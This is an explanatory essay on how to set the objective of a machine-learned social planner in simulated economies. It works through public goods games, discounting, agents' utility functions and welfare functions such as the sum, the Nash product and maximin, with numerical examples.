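# Individual Utility and Social Welfare in Simulated Economies: Setting the Objective of a Machine-Learned Social Planner

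## What an individual agent maximises and what a social planner maximises

In economics, a social planner sets rules for everyone in an economy to maximise social welfare, an overall score of how well the members of the society are doing. The people and firms under those rules are agents, and each chooses its actions to maximise its own utility, a number measuring how well it is doing by its own objective. For most of the idea's history, the planner existed only in equations, as a benchmark for what markets achieve. Researchers now also build planners as computer programs that set taxes, transfers or other rules in a simulated economy, record how the simulated agents respond, and gradually learn which rules raise the welfare score.

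Because agents and the planner maximise different things, the choices that are best for each agent individually can be bad for the group. A game simple enough to solve by hand shows how this happens and what a planner can do about it.

### Four people and a common fund

Four people hold 10 coins each. Each decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common fund, without knowing what the others will do. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6 and pays out in four equal shares, regardless of who put the money in. If person i gives gᵢ coins, that person finishes with

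uᵢ = 10 − gᵢ + 0.4 × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄)

where 0.4 is 1.6 divided by four and, for simplicity, one coin counts as one unit of utility. Economists call this a linear public goods game and have run it in laboratories for decades. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used these very numbers in the version of their experiment where all players started equal. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had the same group size and the same return of 0.4, with 20 tokens a head.

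A coin in the fund brings 0.4 back to its giver and 1.6 to the group as a whole. So the giver is down 0.6 and the group is up 0.6. If each person gives either everything or nothing, there are five possible outcomes:

| People who give | Each giver ends with | Each keeper ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | – | 64 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 | 58 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 52 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 46 |
| 0 | – | 10 | 40 |

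If the other three players give, a player gets 16 coins by giving and 22 by keeping. If none of the others gives, the player gets 4 by giving and 10 by keeping. Keeping always yields 6 coins more, whatever the others do, so all four keeping is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody can gain by changing their own choice alone. It is the only one in this game, and it leaves everyone with 10 coins, when they would each have had 16 if all had given.

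Moving from "all keep" to "all give" would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. An outcome that allows no further Pareto improvement is Pareto efficient. "All give" is efficient, but so is the outcome with one free rider, because no change in anyone's giving can help the three who end with 12 without making the one with 22 worse off. The outcome with two givers is also efficient. The Pareto test rules out the bottom two rows of the table but does not rank the other three.

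Real players start out more generous than the equilibrium and then drift towards it. In Fehr and Gächter's ten-round sessions, between 53 and 75 per cent of people gave nothing in the last round. When players could spend their own money to reduce the earnings of others, giving rose instead. In the groups that could settle on a common standard, 82.5 per cent of people gave their whole endowment in the final round. The textbook prediction was still zero, because a purely selfish player would never pay to punish anyone in the last round. Simulated agents whose utility depends only on their own coins will reproduce the low giving seen without punishment, but not the high giving seen when punishment was possible.

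### Playing again

Selfish players can also cooperate if they expect to go on meeting. For this case each player needs a way to add up coins that arrive at different times, and the usual one is discounted utility:

u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …

The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a gain once for each time step of delay. A player with δ = 0.9 values a coin next round at nine tenths of a coin now.

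Suppose all four follow this plan: give everything as long as everyone has always done so, and after any lapse keep everything for ever. Someone who sticks to the plan gets 16 in every round, worth 16/(1 − δ) in total. Someone who breaks it gets 22 once and 10 in every later round, worth 22 + 10δ/(1 − δ). Sticking to the plan is at least as good when

δ ≥ (22 − 16)/(22 − 10) = 0.5

With δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 160 and defecting 112, so nobody defects. With δ = 0.3, the values are about 22.9 and 26.3, so everybody defects. The general result is due to the game theorist James Friedman. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) restates it. Players who discount the future little enough can sustain any outcome that they all prefer to a Nash equilibrium of the single round, by threatening to return to that equilibrium.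 The threat is credible because keeping everything is in each player's own interest when everyone else does the same. In the four-person game no harsher threat exists, since a player who keeps everything can always secure 10.

So a group may need no planner at all. But the argument leans on several conditions.

One condition is that the game has no known last round. If the end date is fixed, nobody has a reason to give when the final round comes. Defecting in the round before it therefore can't lose anyone future cooperation, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin note that experience and experiments both point to people still cooperating in long but finite games. Theorists have tried to explain this by supposing that players are unsure how rational the others are.

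Repetition can support cooperation among patient players, but it can also support worse outcomes. "All keep, for ever" remains an equilibrium however patient the players are. In another equilibrium, the same person rides free in every round while the other three contribute to the fund. Each giver gets 12 a round, and could get 18 once and 10 thereafter by stopping, so the givers continue if δ is at least 0.75.

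Group size matters too, but it has little effect on how patient people must be. With a thousand people and the same factor of 1.6, the required discount factor rises only to about 0.62. The larger change is that one person's failure to give 10 coins now costs each of the others 0.016 of a coin, which hardly anyone would notice, let alone punish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume's eighteenth-century account of this difficulty, in which two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, but among a thousand people each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

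### The planner's problem

A planner uses a welfare function to rank outcomes that the Pareto test leaves unranked. The function W(u₁, u₂, u₃, u₄) turns everyone's utility into one score for society. The simplest version adds the utilities and ranks "all give" first, with 64. A version that counts only the worst-off person's utility also favours "all give", since that person gets 16 there but 12 when one person rides free. A weighted sum can rank the outcomes differently. Each person's welfare weight sets how much a gain to that person counts, and the game's payoffs don't rule out unequal weights. If one person has more than twice the weight of each of the others, the planner prefers that this person ride free, because they gain 6 coins while the other three lose 4 each, and 6 times anything above 2 exceeds 12.

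In the textbook version of the planner's problem, the planner picks the outcome directly. It maximises W subject only to what is physically possible, and in the game it would simply order everyone to give. A government can seldom do that. More often it sets a mechanism, a rule that maps what people do or report to what they receive or pay, and people then act as suits them. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, describe the planner in this way, as the player who sets the rules of exchange for the others. Its problem has two layers:

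choose the rule r that maximises W(u₁, u₂, u₃, u₄), given that the agents' actions form a Nash equilibrium under r

The solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader chooses the best policy given that followers respond in their own interest. The planner moves first and has to judge each rule by the behaviour it will cause.

Suppose the planner can pay a subsidy of s for each coin given. The giver's return rises from 0.4 to 0.4 + s, so giving becomes each person's best choice once s is above 0.6. Everybody then gives, and the group has 64 coins instead of the 40 it has when s is below 0.6 and nobody gives. At exactly 0.6, people are indifferent. A fine of more than 0.6 on each coin kept would work equally well. Thomas Hobbes also relied on penalties to solve the free rider problem in *Leviathan* (1651). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he left people's self-interest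 as it was and gave a sovereign the power to impose penalties heavy enough to make compliance in their interest.

Whether a subsidy makes giving worthwhile depends on how the planner funds it. Suppose the subsidy s is 0.7 per coin given and the planner charges everyone a fixed 7 coins a round. If everyone gives, each person receives 16 from the fund and 7 in subsidy, pays the charge, and ends with 16. A lone keeper ends with 22 − 7 = 15, so giving is better. Now suppose the planner divides the actual cost of the subsidy equally after each round. A lone keeper lowers everyone's charge to 5.25 and ends with 16.75, so keeping is better. Each coin given now raises the giver's own charge by a quarter of the subsidy on that coin. This raises the threshold for making giving worthwhile from 0.6 to 0.8, and a planner that overlooked it would set the subsidy too low at 0.7.

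Changing how the fund pays out needs no subsidy. If each person gets back 1.6 times what they put in, each does best by giving everything, and Koster and colleagues point out that the resulting equilibrium is also Pareto efficient. The rule in effect turns the common fund into four private investments. This is possible only because the planner can see who gave what and can withhold the proceeds from those who gave nothing.

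### When self-interest is enough, and when it is not

Much of economics concerns settings where private investments and purchases achieve a planner's goals without a planner. The central results are the two fundamental theorems of welfare economics. The first is that every competitive market equilibrium is Pareto efficient if certain conditions hold. There must be a market for every good and every risk. Buyers and sellers must take prices as given and know what they are trading. No one's production or consumption may affect others except through prices, and everyone must always prefer a little more of something.

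To prove this, suppose another allocation made one person better off and nobody worse off. At the going prices, that person's new bundle must cost more than they could spend, or they would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one. In total, the new allocation would cost more than everything the economy has or could profitably produce, so it cannot exist.

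Conversely, under the second theorem, any Pareto-efficient outcome can arise as a market equilibrium if someone first redistributes what people start with. This requires stronger conditions, chiefly that people prefer mixtures to extremes and that production has no increasing returns to scale. It also requires lump-sum transfers, which are payments whose size nobody can change by behaving differently. Governments mostly tax things that people can change, such as how much they earn, and they lack much of the private information needed to set ideal transfers.

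When both theorems hold, a market equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of utilities, with weights that depend on the starting distribution of wealth. If people have the same tastes and an extra coin matters less to those who have more, the rich get larger weights, so a planner who weights everyone equally would choose a different allocation.

The conditions fail in several ways, the best known of which is an externality. This is an effect of a transaction on people who are not party to it, such as a factory's smoke or the pollination that a beekeeper's bees provide to the orchard next door. The common fund is an example because each coin given to it delivers 1.2 coins to the other three people, who pay the giver nothing in return. Public goods have this feature in its purest form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* sets out the usual definition, in which one person's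 use of such a good takes nothing from anyone else's and nobody can shut others out. National defence is the standard example, and self-interested people will pay for too little of it.

Markets also fail when sellers have market power. A monopolist does not take the price as given and profits by selling less at a higher price, so some buyers who would pay more than the good costs to make go without it. Insurance is often missing too. For example, nobody sells a policy against being born with few marketable skills. Taxes and transfers can partly fill that gap by taking from people when things have gone well for them and paying out when things have gone badly. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1986 that equilibrium is generally inefficient where markets are incomplete or information is imperfect, so even a government that knows no more than private traders could find changes that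 help some people and harm none. The proof does not guarantee that an actual government will find them.

An outcome where one person owns everything can be efficient, so unequal distribution is not a market failure in this sense. In the most unequal version of the game that Koster and colleagues tried, the players start with 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins. If everyone gives everything, the fund grows from 16 coins to 25.6 under any rule for sharing it. Equal shares leave each player with 6.4 coins, so the richest ends with less than the 10 they could have kept. Shares in proportion to gifts leave the richest with 16 and the others with 3.2 each. Every player then has more than they started with, but the gap between richest and poorest widens from 8 coins to 12.8. If a coin counts the same for everyone, total utility is the same under both rules, so choosing between the results requires a judgement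 about whose gains matter more.

### From a theorist's fiction to a trained program

The planner in the theorems is a fictional agent that knows everyone's preferences, has no interests of its own and can impose its decisions without friction. An essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking argues that this device lets standard economics evade the question of how institutions are organised. For instance, whether bees and apple trees create an externality depends on who owns them, because a single owner of both businesses, or some form of shared management, would take the pollination into account. The objection has force against a planner that exists only in the mathematics. It has less force against one that somebody must program, because the programmer has to specify which rules the planner may set, what data it receives and what happens when agents try to get round it. Others can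 then inspect those choices, which may still be poor.

Reinforcement learning, a family of techniques by which a program learns from rewards, turned the fiction into a program. At each time step the program observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the program's policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, so that actions followed by a high discounted sum of rewards become more likely. An agent's reward is its own utility, while a learned planner's reward is the welfare score and its actions are the taxes or subsidies. Nobody has to solve for the best response in advance. In the four-person game, agents that began by giving at random would lose 0.6 on each coin given and would learn over many rounds to keep their coins. With an outside subsidy of 0.7, the same algorithm would lead them to give. Several programs learning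 at once are not generally guaranteed to settle into an equilibrium, so researchers have to check whether any agent could still gain by changing its policy.

Planners of this kind have since learned to set income taxes, in the AI Economist project, and learned rules for sharing a common fund. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a simpler planner that learned to reward or penalise players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the two-person relative of the game above. It rewarded cooperation at first, then switched to penalising defection as cooperation spread and the rewards grew expensive. The same switch would save coins in the four-person game, because a subsidy of 0.7 costs 28 coins in every round in which everyone gives, while a fine on kept coins costs nothing once nobody keeps any.

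## Writing down the agents' utility and the weight given to the future

In the common-fund game, one coin counted as one unit of utility, whoever held it. This is too crude for an economy where people work for their coins and a planner taxes them, because the effect of a tax depends on how much each person values an extra coin and how burdensome they find the work.

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, built an economy of this kind. Agents walk about a grid gathering wood and stone, which they trade or turn into houses for coins. A learned planner sets income tax rates and pays the revenue back in equal shares. Each agent's utility at any moment is

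u = (C^(1−h) − 1)/(1 − h) − L

where C is the number of coins the agent holds and L is all the labour it has done so far. The curvature h sets how quickly extra coins lose their value as an agent gets richer. Economists call the part in coins isoelastic utility, because a one per cent rise in C lowers the value of the next coin by h per cent at every level of wealth. As h approaches 1, this part turns into the logarithm of C.

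### What the curvature does

An extra coin adds roughly 1/C^h to utility. The table compares someone who holds 10 coins with someone who holds 1,000.

| Curvature h | Value of a coin to the poorer agent | Value of a coin to the richer agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 10,000 |

Suppose a planner that adds up utilities can move a coin from the richer agent to the poorer one, but part of the coin is lost in the transfer. With h = 0, no loss is acceptable. With h = 0.23, the value Zheng and colleagues chose, the transfer is worth making if more than about 35 per cent of the coin arrives. With h = 1, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. The choice of utility function can therefore settle much of the case for redistribution before anyone chooses a welfare function.

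The curvature also affects when agents stop working. An agent that gathers its own materials spends at least 2.5 units of labour on a house, and the least skilled builders get 10 coins for it. If such a builder already has 10 coins, the house adds 5.4 to the coin part of its utility, so building is worth the effort. If it has 1,000 coins, the house adds only 2.0, and the agent does better to rest. A tax can also make an agent stop building. For a builder with 100 coins, an untaxed house adds 3.4, but a tax rate of 50 per cent cuts this to 1.7, so the agent stops. In an economy of four agents, it would get back a quarter of its own tax, which is too little to change the decision.

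Zheng and colleagues roughly calibrated skills and labour costs so that agents would have to think strategically about how to earn, and so that the resulting incomes would resemble the American distribution of 2018. At h = 0.23, an agent whose wealth doubles values the next coin 15 per cent less. Matching incomes does not establish that people value money this way, because a different curvature combined with different labour costs might produce much the same incomes. The agents also start with no coins, which gives them a utility of minus infinity for any h of 1 or more, so a designer who wanted curvature that strong would have to give every agent some coins at the start.

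The formula doesn't account for agents who are ill or who enjoy building, because a given action requires the same labour from everyone. It also leaves out any benefit from spending coins, as opposed to holding them, and any concern for how other agents are doing. The same paper has a simpler economy in which agents choose only their hours. There h is in effect zero, so any preference for helping the poor has to come from the planner's welfare weights. The disutility of labour rises with the power 3.5 of hours worked, so doubling an agent's hours makes it about eleven times as large.

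### How time enters

The textbook sum from the repeated common-fund game, u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …, includes utility at every step. Zheng and colleagues instead reward each agent for the change in its utility from one step to the next, and the planner for the change in social welfare. Each run has 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years, and the agents and the planner use the same discount factor, 0.998.

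A discount factor of 0.998 per step is close to 1, but it compounds. Since 0.998^1000 is about 0.135, a welfare gain in the last of 1,000 steps counts about a seventh as much as the same gain in the first. The weight on a gain halves about every 346 steps, or three and a half tax years.

Coins also lose value over time because agents get richer. At h = 0.23, a coin for an agent who has 1,000 at the end of the run adds about a third as much utility as a coin for one who has 10 at the start. Multiplying by the discount factor of 0.135 makes the late coin count about one twenty-first as much as the early one. A planner that didn't discount utility would still count the late coin at about a third of the early one, so discounting money and discounting utility need separate justifications.

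Rewarding changes has a further consequence. If one adds up an agent's discounted changes, includes its starting utility and rearranges the terms, the total is

(1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + … + δ^999 u₉₉₉) + δ^1000 u₁₀₀₀

This is a weighted average of the agent's utility at every moment of the run. The final moment gets 13.5 per cent of the weight, and the earlier moments share the rest. If δ were exactly 1, the earlier utilities would cancel and only u₁₀₀₀ would remain. The planner would then rank policies by the final state alone, regardless of how long people had been poor before it.

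In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), where language models play both the taxpayers and the planner, "undiscounted" means something else. Workers get utility from each step's income, not from a stock of coins, and both workers and planner add up these amounts with equal weight on every step. Hardship in the middle of a run therefore counts as much as hardship at the end. But the discount factor has little effect on which tax schedule is best in this economy. Skills are fixed and nobody saves, so a schedule that is best in one year is best in every other. Discounting starts to matter when something carries over from one period to the next, such as savings or education.

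Zheng and colleagues probably did not choose the discount factor of 0.998 to express a view about how much the future should count. They list it among their training settings, along with the learning rates. Reinforcement learning often works better with a discount factor below 1, because rewards far in the future are noisy and hard to trace to the action that caused them. Whatever the reason for choosing 0.998, the planner still uses it to weight future rewards when ranking policies.

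### How patient the planner should be

Philosophers and economists have argued about the planner's discount factor for about a century. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save and refused to give later enjoyments less weight than earlier ones. He called such discounting "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. Delay does not make an enjoyment smaller, and most of the people who will have the later enjoyments have no say in how much is saved.

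Ramsey calculated how much saving his position requires. He assumed a highest attainable level of utility, which he called Bliss. His rule is that the amount saved, times the utility of an extra pound spent, should equal the difference between Bliss and present utility. In his example, Bliss is 8, a family spending £200 a year has a utility of 3, and an extra pound spent adds about 1/60. The family should then save (8 − 3) × 60 = £300 a year, which is three fifths of an income of £500. Ramsey admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

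Ramsey measured utility as a shortfall from Bliss because the total utility of a community that lasts forever would otherwise be infinite. Discounting is the more common way to keep the total finite. In a simulation with 1,000 steps the total is already finite, so the designer cannot justify discounting this way.

An alternative is to give the planner the same patience as the people it plans for. Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, review the usual way of doing this, which is to infer the discount rate from market prices. In an ideal market, everyone trades present for future consumption at the same prices, and those prices also reflect what money could earn elsewhere. If private investment returns 5 per cent, money spent on a public project that returns 2 per cent would earn more in private investment. The argument assumes that markets are close to ideal and that the preferences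 people reveal in them are the ones that should count, which leaves out the preferences of people not yet born.

Even a planner that cares only about people alive today may have reason to be more patient than they are. Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The Social Discount Rate*, start from the possibility that people regret how much they spent in the past. Suppose someone today values tomorrow's utility at 0.8 times today's. If tomorrow they value the previous day's utility at 1.25 times that day's, they rank every plan the same way on both days and have no regret. But most people don't rate past pleasures above present ones. If tomorrow's self also values the previous day at 0.8, then today's self weights the two days 1 to 0.8 and tomorrow's self weights them 0.8 to 1. A planner that adds these weights values both days equally. On this account, the choices people make for themselves are the most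 short-sighted of all the Pareto-efficient ones, because they give no weight to later selves' preferences.

Farhi and Werning (2006), in *Inequality, Social Discounting and Progressive Estate Taxation*, apply similar arithmetic to families. A parent gets utility u(c₀) from consumption and also cares about the child, so the parent's welfare is u(c₀) + δu(c₁). The child's welfare is u(c₁). A planner that adds the parent's welfare to α times the child's is maximising

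u(c₀) + (δ + α)u(c₁)

If the parent's discount factor, δ, is 0.6 and the planner's direct weight on the child, α, is 0.2, the planner's discount factor is 0.8. Any direct weight on the child makes the planner more patient than the parent.

Leaving out the child's direct weight is hard to defend, because a child with indifferent parents would then have no weight at all. One possible objection to including it is that it counts the child twice, once through the parent's affection and once directly.

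Giving the future more weight than individuals do has large effects on inequality. *Inequality and Social Discounting* (Farhi and Werning, 2007) models a planner that cannot observe people's needs or productivity, so it uses rewards and penalties to maintain their incentives. If only the first generation counts, the most efficient method is to spread each reward or penalty over all later descendants. Luck then accumulates across generations, inequality grows without limit, and everyone's consumption eventually tends to zero. With any social discount factor above the private one, rewards and penalties fall more heavily on near descendants, consumption drifts back towards the average, and nobody stays in misery permanently. In a simplified version with two groups and no hidden information, the relative gap in consumption is eventually multiplied each generation by the ratio of the private factor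 to the social one. With a private factor of 0.6 and a social factor of 0.8, the gap shrinks by a quarter per generation.

How far these arguments apply to a simulated economy depends on its agents. In Gather-Trade-Build, the same agents live through the whole run, so the planner has no future generations to neglect. Caplin and Leahy's argument about regret could still apply, but Farhi and Werning's would need agents who die and leave something to heirs.

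### When people discount at different rates

So far everyone has had the same discount factor. If discount factors differ, a planner that respects all of them can end up reversing its own plans. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) illustrates this with a household of two people, one with a discount factor of 0.5 and the other 0.8, who choose by adding up their discounted utilities. They must choose between 10 units of utility each today and 15 each tomorrow. Today's option is worth 10 + 10 = 20, and tomorrow's is worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options are pushed back by a day, the 10 is worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and the 15 is worth 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. But when the next day comes, they face the original choice again and take the 10.

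The reversal comes from adding the two people's discounted utilities, as neither person's preferences have changed. Between today and tomorrow, the pair acts as if it had a discount factor of 0.65, the average of their individual factors. This rises to about 0.68 between tomorrow and the day after, and to almost 0.80 ten days ahead. The impatient person cares so little about distant days that the patient person's preferences almost entirely determine the pair's choices about them. Ramsey had seen the danger of a discount rate that varies in this way. If people in 1928 discounted the first fifty years more heavily than later ones, they would compare 2000 with 2050 at a lower rate than people alive in 2000 would.

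Jackson and Yariv prove that the same problem arises with other ways of combining utilities. Suppose a collective utility function is smooth, respects unanimous preferences and treats choices between future dates the same way however far off they are. If people's discount factors differ, the function must follow one person's preferences and ignore everyone else's. The published version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), also shows that non-dictatorial voting methods give intransitive choices, in which A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

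In Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiments, people chose payment streams for others who had different discount factors. Three quarters of these human planners were more impatient about immediate choices than about later ones, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent over time. Just under a third acted as if they were maximising the sum of payoffs. The rest also gave some weight to equality.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, point out that the theorem assumes the planner judges the future by the same standard on every date. Without that assumption, a planner can stick to its plans by multiplying each person's welfare weight by that person's discount factor as each day passes. In the household, equal weights today become about 0.38 for the impatient person and 0.62 for the patient one tomorrow. With those weights, 15 units a day later are worth 10.3 units immediately,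 so the pair waits as planned. After ten days, however, the impatient person has less than 1 per cent of the weight.

Millner and Heal give a case where shifting the weights looks reasonable, though it may seem harsh. Twin sisters aged 60, Ada and Bertha, inherit a fortune, which a planner splits equally between them. Ada is impatient and over the next ten years spends her share much faster than Bertha. A planner that kept the original weights and looked only forward would then take money from Bertha and give it to Ada. Shifting the weights avoids this because it amounts to judging the sisters by their whole lives since the inheritance. Millner and Heal find fixed weights more plausible as a description of decisions across generations, where each set of decision-makers may start afresh.

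Zheng and colleagues give every agent and the planner the same discount factor, so they don't have to choose between different ones. If the agents' factors differ, a designer could give the planner its own, say 0.9. The planner's choices would then be consistent, but they could go against what every agent prefers. Suppose the two household members are offered 10 units today or 12 tomorrow. They value tomorrow's option at 6 and 9.6, so both would take the 10. The planner values it at 10.8 and makes them wait. This helps them if their impatience is a mistake, but if it is simply what they want, both are worse off by their own standards.

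### Which preferences should count

Impatience is one of several preferences that a designer might hesitate to include in a welfare score. Others come from factual mistakes, a wish to harm someone else, or political views about how other people should live. The utility function in Gather-Trade-Build excludes all of these because it depends only on coins and labour, while Karten and colleagues include some of them.

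They give each simulated worker a persona, a short description of a person's job, circumstances and opinions. An entrepreneur who works more than 60 hours a week feels that higher taxes punish success. A schoolteacher thinks that the wealthy should pay more. In one version of the simulation, a language model playing the persona decides at each step whether the worker is satisfied, and a dissatisfied worker loses a fixed amount:

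u = (utility from income and labour) − φ if dissatisfied

Karten and colleagues set this dissatisfaction penalty φ so that a tax schedule one bracket away from what the worker wants halves the worker's utility. In a sample of the model's reasoning, an entrepreneur earning about $180,000 keeps 68 cents of the next dollar, above a target of 65, and pays about 22 per cent in tax overall, below a limit of 25, so the model outputs "satisfied".

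The penalty for dissatisfaction can easily outweigh the effect of money. If a tax change raises the teacher's utility by 20 units and lowers the entrepreneur's by 5, welfare rises by 15 under equal weights. If the change also makes the entrepreneur dissatisfied, with a penalty of 50, welfare falls by 35. Karten and colleagues weight workers by the inverse of their pre-tax income, so if the entrepreneur earned four times as much as the teacher, the change would still raise welfare, but by about 6 instead of the nearly 19 it would be without the penalty. Under either weighting, a persona that is easily dissatisfied has more influence on taxes than one that isn't. One typical worker's utility began about 30,000 units below the level that income and labour alone would give. The planner's later schedules removed almost all of that difference, so part of what it learned was how to avoid dissatisfying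 people.

Whether that is an improvement depends on what the annoyance is about, which a yes-or-no verdict doesn't record. The entrepreneur in the sample also complains that government spending feels inefficient, but the simulated government spends nothing and pays all its revenue back to the workers in equal shares. If that complaint had decided the verdict, a false belief would have halved the worker's utility and pushed the planner towards lower taxes. The teacher's view that the rich should pay more, by contrast, is an opinion about fairness and need not rest on a mistake. Counting it still means that the teacher affects the welfare score through other people's tax bills as well as their own.

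The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1970s for removing some preferences before adding up the rest. He distinguished the preferences people show from their true preferences, the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. He thought only true preferences should count, because satisfying a mistaken one does not give people what they really want. He also excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. He argued that utilitarians care about everyone's preferences out of goodwill towards others, and that goodwill gives no reason to help one person hurt another.

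Robert Goodin, a political theorist, defended this kind of filtering in the 1980s and called it "laundering" preferences. He argued that we count people's preferences because we respect people, and that the same respect is a reason to disregard preferences that degrade others. He added that people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, a smoker who wants to stop wanting cigarettes would not want a planner to count the craving at full strength.

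The standard reply is that filtering is paternalistic. Somebody has to decide which preferences are mistaken, and a designer can describe almost any inconvenient preference that way. Millner and Heal's review reports the same complaint against planners whose discount rate comes from ethics instead of markets. The complaint is strongest when the planner overrides people for their own good, as it did with the household that wanted 10 units today. It is weaker against a filter for spite, which protects the victim and doesn't require the planner to know what is good for the spiteful person. Political opinions are the hardest case, because leaving them out discards moral convictions along with prejudices, but counting them as gains and losses of utility makes the welfare score depend on political opinion and gives the angriest people the most influence over it.

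In a simulation, the designer can leave some of the agents' preferences out of the welfare measure without making the agents less realistic. An agent's utility function is used to predict its behaviour, and the planner can use a different function to calculate welfare. Workers could still resent taxes and respond accordingly, while the planner counted only their income and labour. Impatient agents could likewise keep their own discount factor under a more patient planner. The planner would then have to anticipate the effects of resentment and impatience without changing its goals because of them, and it would choose some policies that every agent in the simulation would reject.

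## Choosing a welfare function and checking what it rewards

Different welfare functions can rank different policies highest. Suppose three tax policies would give four people the following utilities, where one coin again counts as one unit.

| Policy | First person | Second person | Third person | Fourth person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 40 | 130 | 200 |
| B | 25 | 30 | 40 | 85 | 180 |
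| C | 33 | 34 | 35 | 38 | 140 |

Policy A produces the most and distributes it least evenly. Policy C distributes its output almost equally but produces 60 less than A. Switching between any two of the three policies makes someone worse off, so the Pareto test can't rank them.

The choice would be easier if redistribution didn't shrink total income. Kleiner (2025), in *Simulating Tax Policy*, derives the textbook result for incomes that don't respond to taxes. If extra coins matter less to people who have more, a planner that adds up utilities should tax until everyone has the same income. Most other welfare functions lead to the same answer, but their answers differ when equalising incomes shrinks the total, as it does between A and C.

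### Sums, products and minimums

The plain sum is

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N

where N is the number of people. Policy A has the highest sum. Moving 5 units from the first person to the fourth would leave the sum unchanged, since it doesn't depend on who has what.

A weighted sum, W = ω₁u₁ + ω₂u₂ + … + ω_N u_N, gives each person a fixed welfare weight ω. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 from the first person to the fourth, policy B has the highest welfare at 355, compared with 310 for A and 342 for C. But the weights are tied to particular people, so the first person would keep the largest weight even if they became the richest.

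The Nash product multiplies the utilities:

W = u₁ × u₂ × … × u_N

The product of utilities comes from John Nash's work on bargaining around 1950. It responds to percentage changes, so raising the first person's utility under A from 10 to 11 increases the product as much as raising the fourth person's from 130 to 143. The product is 1.04 million for A, 2.55 million for B and 1.49 million for C. Adding the logarithms of the utilities gives the same ranking with smaller numbers.

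The sum and the product both belong to a family that economists associate with Anthony Atkinson, who used it to measure inequality in 1970:

W = [(u₁^(1−ε) + u₂^(1−ε) + … + u_N^(1−ε)) / N]^(1/(1−ε))

The inequality parameter ε is zero or more. At ε = 0 the formula is the ordinary average, which ranks policies as the sum does. As ε approaches 1 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks them as the Nash product does. At ε = 2 it is the harmonic mean. The score is the utility that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. With ε = 1, policy A scores 31.9, so a planner would choose any equal distribution that gave each person more than 31.9 over policy A, even though the average under A is 50.

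The parameter ε also sets how much the planner would take from one person to help another. Under policy A, the fourth person has 13 times as much as the first. For small amounts, the planner would take up to 13^ε units from the fourth person to give the first person one more unit. This limit is 1 unit with the sum, 13 with the Nash product and 169 with the harmonic mean. Policy A gives the highest welfare when ε is below about 0.35, policy B when ε is between about 0.35 and about 2.55, and policy C when ε is higher.

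As ε grows without limit, only the worst-off person's utility matters, and the formula becomes maximin:

W = the smallest of u₁, u₂, …, u_N

Maximin ranks C first because its worst-off person has the highest utility, 33. It would rank C equal to a policy giving the four people utilities of 33, 60, 70 and 80. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off people, then the third, and so on. No formula that gives each outcome a single number can reproduce leximin over all possible utilities, which is a problem for a reinforcement-learning planner because its reward must be a number. Setting ε high gives a workable approximation.

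Two conditions help to compare these formulas. The Pareto condition requires the score to rise whenever someone gains and nobody loses. The Pigou-Dalton condition requires it to rise when a better-off person gives something to a worse-off one and stays at least as well off as the recipient. The table also includes equality times productivity, the formula Zheng and colleagues used in the AI Economist.

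| Welfare function | A | B | C | Pareto condition | Pigou-Dalton condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | **200** | 180 | 140 | Met | Score unchanged by transfers |
| Weighted sum | depends on weights | depends on weights | depends on weights | Met if all weights are positive | Fails if a better-off person has more weight |
| Nash product (as geometric mean) | 31.9 | **40.0** | 35.0 | Met | Met |
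| Harmonic mean | 21.9 | **36.3** | 34.9 | Met | Met |
| Maximin | 10 | 25 | **33** | Score certain to rise only if everyone gains | Score never falls, but may not rise |
| Leximin | third | second | **first** | Met | Met |
| Equality times productivity | 73.3 | 116.7 | **134.7** | Score certain to rise only if everyone gains | Met |

The entries for the Nash product and harmonic mean assume that all utilities are positive, but in Gather-Trade-Build, the AI Economist's simulated economy, an agent with no coins has a utility of about −1.3. Four such agents have a product of about 2.8. If they all improved to −0.5, the product would fall to 0.06, so a planner trained on it would lose reward for helping them. A designer can add a constant to every utility to make them all positive, but the choice of constant affects how the product ranks policies. It doesn't affect how the sum ranks them, because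 adding the same constant to everyone's utility raises every policy's score equally.

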